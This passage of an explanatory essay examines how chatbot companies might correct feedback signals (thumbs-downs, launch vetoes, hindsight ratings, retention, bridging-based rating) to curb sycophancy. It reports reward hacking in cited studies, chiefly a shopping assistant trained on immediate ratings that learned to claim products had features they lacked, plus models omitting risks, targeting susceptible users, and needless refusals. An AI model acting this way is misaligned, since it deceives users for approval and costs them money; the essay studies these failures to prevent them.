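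Asking a user to compare two replies to the same prompt removes many of these problems, because the topic, the user's mood and the earlier conversation are the same for both. But it doesn't separate features that usually occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data. As it rose from 0 to 0.9, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. On pairs where the two features tended to conflict, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 percent. A reward model can therefore predict ordinary ratings well even if it has learned to reward the wrong feature.

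Reweighting cannot remove a bias that all raters share. If three groups of users prefer agreement to correction in 55, 60 and 70 percent of comparisons, every weighted average lies between 55 and 70 percent. Reweighting can favour correction only if at least one group prefers correction. The company would then have to decide that this group deserves more influence than its size gives it, which is a judgment about whose ratings are right, not a statistical fix.

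### Thumbs-down as a fault report

OpenAI argues that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If so, the company could give thumbs-ups little weight in training and investigate thumbs-downs. Reviewers or a language model would check whether each reply rated thumbs-down was at fault, and only confirmed faults would become tests or training examples. This check is essential because it lets reviewers dismiss a thumbs-down from a user who merely disliked being corrected.

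There is little evidence that thumbs-downs are more informative than thumbs-ups. Han and colleagues found that new users whose first-day feedback had a 10-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-downs had 7 percent lower odds of staying. That link is slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-ups and about as strong as the one for hearts. Nie and colleagues modeled five signals, including thumbs-downs and written complaints, and kept only the models of thumbs-ups and continued chats because those performed most reliably. Their goal was engagement, so a team looking for factual errors might have chosen differently.

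Fault reports should be good at finding broken code and needless refusals, but they miss most sycophancy, since people who enjoy being flattered have no reason to complain. The part of this policy that helps with sycophancy is giving less weight to thumbs-ups, but that also discounts the thumbs-ups people give to clear, correct answers.

### Letting behaviour tests veto a launch

A release test can undo careful training if the company ships whichever candidate users like best. Under a veto, the company sets limits on certain behaviours in advance and rejects any model that exceeds them, whatever its A/B results. OpenAI promised something similar after withdrawing its April 2025 update. Meta's character models had to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies, before deployment. But the main response measures that Nie and colleagues list include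 preachiness and needless refusals, not sycophancy, so a model could have become more flattering without failing any of them.

A veto needs a test large enough to detect the change that matters. With 100 test conversations per model, a rise in sycophantic replies from 20 to 25 percent could easily be chance. With 1,000 per model, the same rise would be statistically significant. The limit should also be a fixed rate of sycophantic replies. If each version may be 2 points more sycophantic than the one before, ten releases can add 20 points while each passes the test. The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was already sycophantic, so it would have been a poor standard for judging the next one.

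Even a strict veto can catch only the problems its test measures. The models that Mohsin and colleagues trained would have shown clear progress on a test of whether they accept wrong answers suggested by users, but no progress on a test of uncritical moral endorsement. Standard sycophancy tests also missed the simulated model that had learned to target a susceptible 2 percent of users.

Testing many candidates also weakens a veto. If an unacceptable model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck and a company tests 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Retesting the chosen candidate on new conversations, with a grader that played no part in training, would catch most of these lucky passes.

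## Asking for a better signal

All of these corrections start from ratings that users gave immediately, often before they could know whether a reply had helped. A company can also ask users later, or ask them a different question.

### Ratings with hindsight

A hindsight rating is one a person gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences of a reply. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on such ratings. In each simulated conversation, a customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a TV, and either picks one of three products or buys nothing. The assistant can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.

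A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. In ordinary training it chose right after the customer's decision, while in hindsight training it was first shown whether the product met the customer's requirement.

Liang and colleagues also scored how much each customer really benefited. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers the score.

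After Llama-2-7B was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true benefit fell to −0.71. An average that low means at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they wanted. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction ended lower, at 0.41, but true benefit rose to 0.18.

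The team then had 200 people shop with assistants trained from a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
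| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a release test using immediate ratings could easily have picked the worse one. Because the study didn't include the untrained model, it doesn't show how much of the gap is a benefit of hindsight and how much is damage from training on immediate ratings.

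An immediate rating partly reflects what the user expects to happen, and an assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Hindsight feedback replaces the expectation with an outcome that the simulator generates without relying on the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because the assistant cannot distort the simulated outcome. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own small model, true benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

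This test was easy for the simulator because a table listed each product's features. For a letter to a landlord, the simulator would have to invent the landlord's reaction from the user's account alone. The assistant can't change the simulator's mistakes, but it can learn to give advice that gets higher ratings because of them. If simulated landlords always back down, furious letters will get high hindsight ratings. Williams and colleagues' model learned to leave out mention of risks in much the same way, because its simulated users enjoyed taking those risks.

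The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, anything that happens later can change the comparison between two replies by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the most and least a single step can be worth, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose a step is a week, γ is 0.9 and each week is worth between 0 and 1. Then all the weeks together are worth at most 10. A rater who sees ten weeks of consequences could still miss up to 3.1 of that, but a rater who sees 50 weeks would miss less than 0.05.

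Even when users know the outcome, their feedback can mislead if they can only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose a chatbot tells travellers to skip insurance. Each saves $50, but one in 100 loses $20,000. About 99 percent would approve in hindsight, although the advice cost travellers an average of $150 each. Hindsight feedback can also miss harm from advice not to act. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would not have marked down an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase.

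### Asking real users later

A company could wait and ask the user, "Did this help?", instead of simulating the outcome. Most of the experience with such questions comes from recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos in a feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven major platforms. Some platforms ask users about their last session at the start of the next one.

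That question reaches only people who come back. If a chatbot helps half its users and drives the other half away, everyone who answers will say it helped. Emailing the question would reach some of those who left, but many would ignore it.

The company also has to work out which reply helped. Someone who discussed their marriage with a chatbot in twelve conversations, and also talked to two friends and a counsellor, would struggle to say. Specific questions help, such as asking a user whether they sent the letter to their landlord and what happened next. But some users may find such questions intrusive, and the outcome of a business plan may not be known until long after the company has replaced the model.

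To train on follow-up answers, a company would probably need a reward model that predicts them, since it can't wait weeks for a score on every new reply. This model would have to judge the advice without knowing how it turned out. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real ones, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation. A weak predictor of real benefit may still be more useful than a strong predictor of flattery, as long as training doesn't optimise too hard for it.

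Release tests are an easier place to start, because they need only an average for each version. Suppose one version helps 70 percent of users and another helps 68 percent. A company would need about 8,400 answers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 5 percent of users answer, it would have to ask roughly 170,000 people per version, which is feasible for ChatGPT but not for most smaller products.

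### Retention and dependence

Companies often use retention as a long-term measure instead, because they can observe it for every user without asking them anything. Retention can correct some of the mistakes that come from relying on short-term measures. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months.

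Poor quality can eventually drive people away from a chatbot, but they keep returning if they depend on it. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude for romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, used them almost word for word and immediately returned for the next one. These users would probably have visited less often if the chatbot had taught them to write their own messages.

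Frequent use isn't in itself a sign of harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars without becoming less able to live by their values. The same may be true of a programmer who uses a chatbot every day. Retention metrics count that programmer and someone who can't text a partner without help as equal successes. They also count users who leave as equal failures, whether they solved their problem or gave up.

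OpenAI has acknowledged part of this problem. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it still counts return visits as evidence of usefulness, and it promised better long-term measures without describing them.

OpenAI still sets growth goals for usage, as in the October 2025 memo about daily users. That December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition and asked for better personalisation, speed and reliability, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users. These sources show which measures OpenAI's managers watch, but not which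 rewards the company uses in training.

Han and colleagues at Meta propose extending their method from hearts to "long-term satisfaction metrics like retention, engagement, and trust". Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also put more trust in the chatbots that endorsed their behaviour, so even trust, which sounds like the safest of these metrics, could select for endorsement.

Asking people how satisfied they are with the whole product avoids some of these problems, but their answers barely change when the product does. Cunningham and colleagues report that a major change to Facebook's ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5 percent. Broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization typically moved by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

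A company can also leave engagement out of the reward and still measure it afterwards. Alibaba's shopping assistant suggests follow-up questions that customers can click. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model score each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factual and whether it added information. They multiplied the three scores, so a false suggestion scored low overall however attractive it was. The new version increased the company's measure of chat activity by 6.8 percent and orders by 8.5 percent compared with an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning.

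The team avoided training on predicted clicks partly because a new product has too few clicks, and partly because people click on unhelpful suggestions. Its results suggest that a company can reward quality without losing engagement. The live test measured activity and sales, so the results don't show whether customers bought what they needed.

### Better questions

A thumbs-up lets the user decide what to judge. Recommender platforms often ask users something more specific about a single item, such as whether it was informative or worth their time. They usually survey a random sample of users, which avoids some of the bias in volunteered ratings. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted answers to such questions. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to "worth your time" when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

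Workshop participants had often found that asking people whether they liked a post got very different answers from asking whether it was good for the world. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by using a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to help separate good videos from excellent ones.

Some evidence suggests that better-worded rating questions would also reduce the reward for taking sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI replies on 20 political issues, such as abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.75 when a reply argued for the participant's own side and about 0.69 when it gave both sides a paragraph. When the researchers asked whether the reply was fair, the two-sided reply scored at most 2 percent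 lower. Training on fairness ratings would therefore push a model towards one-sided answers much less than training on approval would.

The same question might work less well for personal quarrels, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". More reflection doesn't always make users want less agreement either. The feed Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences still contained attacks on the other side.

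Asking users directly whether a response was accurate could work like the prompts that ask people to consider accuracy before sharing news, especially if "I didn't check" were one of the answers. The company could then give more weight to ratings from people who ran the code or opened the source.

### Approval across camps

Bridging changes whose approval counts, by rewarding content that people who usually disagree both like. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which users of X write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe the formula it uses to predict each rating:

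rating ≈ μ + user intercept + note intercept + user factor × note factor

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and the user intercept is how generous a rater is. The user factor places raters on a scale using only their votes and no survey of their politics, and the note factor measures which end of that scale a note appeals to. The note intercept is the helpfulness left over after the other terms are accounted for, and the system uses it to choose which notes to publish.

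Suppose raters in camp A have a factor of 1, those in camp B have a factor of −1, and all are equally generous. Camp A provides three quarters of the ratings. Leaving aside the penalties used in fitting, the model would score two notes like this:

| | Liked by camp A | Liked by camp B | Total approval | μ + note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 70% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
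| Bridging note | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |

The partisan note has more approval in total, but its factor accounts for the difference between the camps, so its intercept is lower. Both camps rate the bridging note about the same, so its approval goes into the intercept.

If everyone in camp A liked a note and no one else has rated it, the intercept and the factor could explain the ratings equally well. The fitting process therefore penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors. Here, the factor gets five sixths of the credit and the intercept gets one sixth, so a note can't easily get published on one camp's approval alone. X still uses a single scale of this kind, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026).

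In a survey, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes picked by this method were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes picked by an 84 percent supermajority of raters, the figure was 22 percent. But the team had also used this survey to choose the method from several algorithms, so the 41 percent may partly reflect luck. In the next survey, which used different notes, the figure for the chosen method was 26 percent.

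### Bridging in private chats

A private reply usually gets at most one rating, from the user who requested the reply. One rating isn't enough to separate a reply's intercept from its factor. Wojcik and colleagues excluded notes with fewer than five ratings.

A company could instead pay people from different camps to rate the same replies, as Stray and colleagues did. One-sided replies had an average approval below 0.5 from the other side, while balanced replies did almost equally well with both sides. Balance reduced approval much more on some issues than on others, and on abortion, conservative participants' approval fell by 26 percent. The researchers used these ratings only to evaluate replies, not to train a model.

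In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose a reward model that would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note. It would estimate the note's intercept from those predictions and use that intercept as the reward. In principle this could work for private chats, because the reward model could learn from similar replies to different people. Li and colleagues warn that the method could reward persuasive but inaccurate notes, or a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest an extra reward for novelty to counter blandness.

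Like reweighting, bridging can't remove a preference that every camp shares. If everyone enjoys praise, praise raises the intercept. A conservative and a liberal who are each told they are right may both give a thumbs-up, and a reward model could learn to score agreement with the user as appealing to both camps. Their disagreement would show only if they rated the same reply. In a quarrel between two people, the opposing camp is the other person, who usually doesn't rate the reply.

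Several projects come close to training on bridging. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI system that wrote 1,614 Community Notes over three months. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. The system followed prompts and was not trained on the ratings.

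*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trains models to give balanced political answers, but an AI judge scores the balance. Unhelpful answers earn no reward, so a model can't succeed by refusing to engage. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains on citations and calls this "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", the same name Li and colleagues gave their proposal. Citations measure total approval, so this isn't bridging. None of these projects trained a chatbot on approval from opposing camps.

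### Whose preferences count

Critics could call this paternalistic. An adult who wants comfort after a quarrel, or wants someone else to decide, may know exactly what they are asking for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' high ratings of risky conversations may reflect a real desire to defer, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. A company can also use a survey to hide its own judgment. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

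The best reply is that a considered preference is also the user's own. In the shopping study, people rated the misleading assistant much lower once they knew what they had bought. A company that trains on the second rating is still following its users' preferences, but at a point when they know more. There is no special reason to treat the thumbs-up as the user's true preference, since the company also chose that question and when to ask it.

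This reply is most convincing when the user has learned a fact, such as that the TV doesn't have 8K resolution. It is weaker when only their mood has changed, because someone who regrets an angry message doesn't always have better judgment than when they sent it. People may also say they want criticism because it sounds admirable. The reply also doesn't justify bridging, which gives a user's approval less weight because other people disagree. Bridging needs a separate defence, such as the value of a source that both sides trust.

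Letting users choose in advance how much they want to be challenged would respect their preferences more directly, but most people never change a setting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on an option to hide like counts. Only 0.72 percent of users turned it on when it was off by default, while 35 percent left it on when it was on by default. A chatbot company's default will therefore decide how much most of its users are challenged, even if that default is the model that got the most thumbs-ups.
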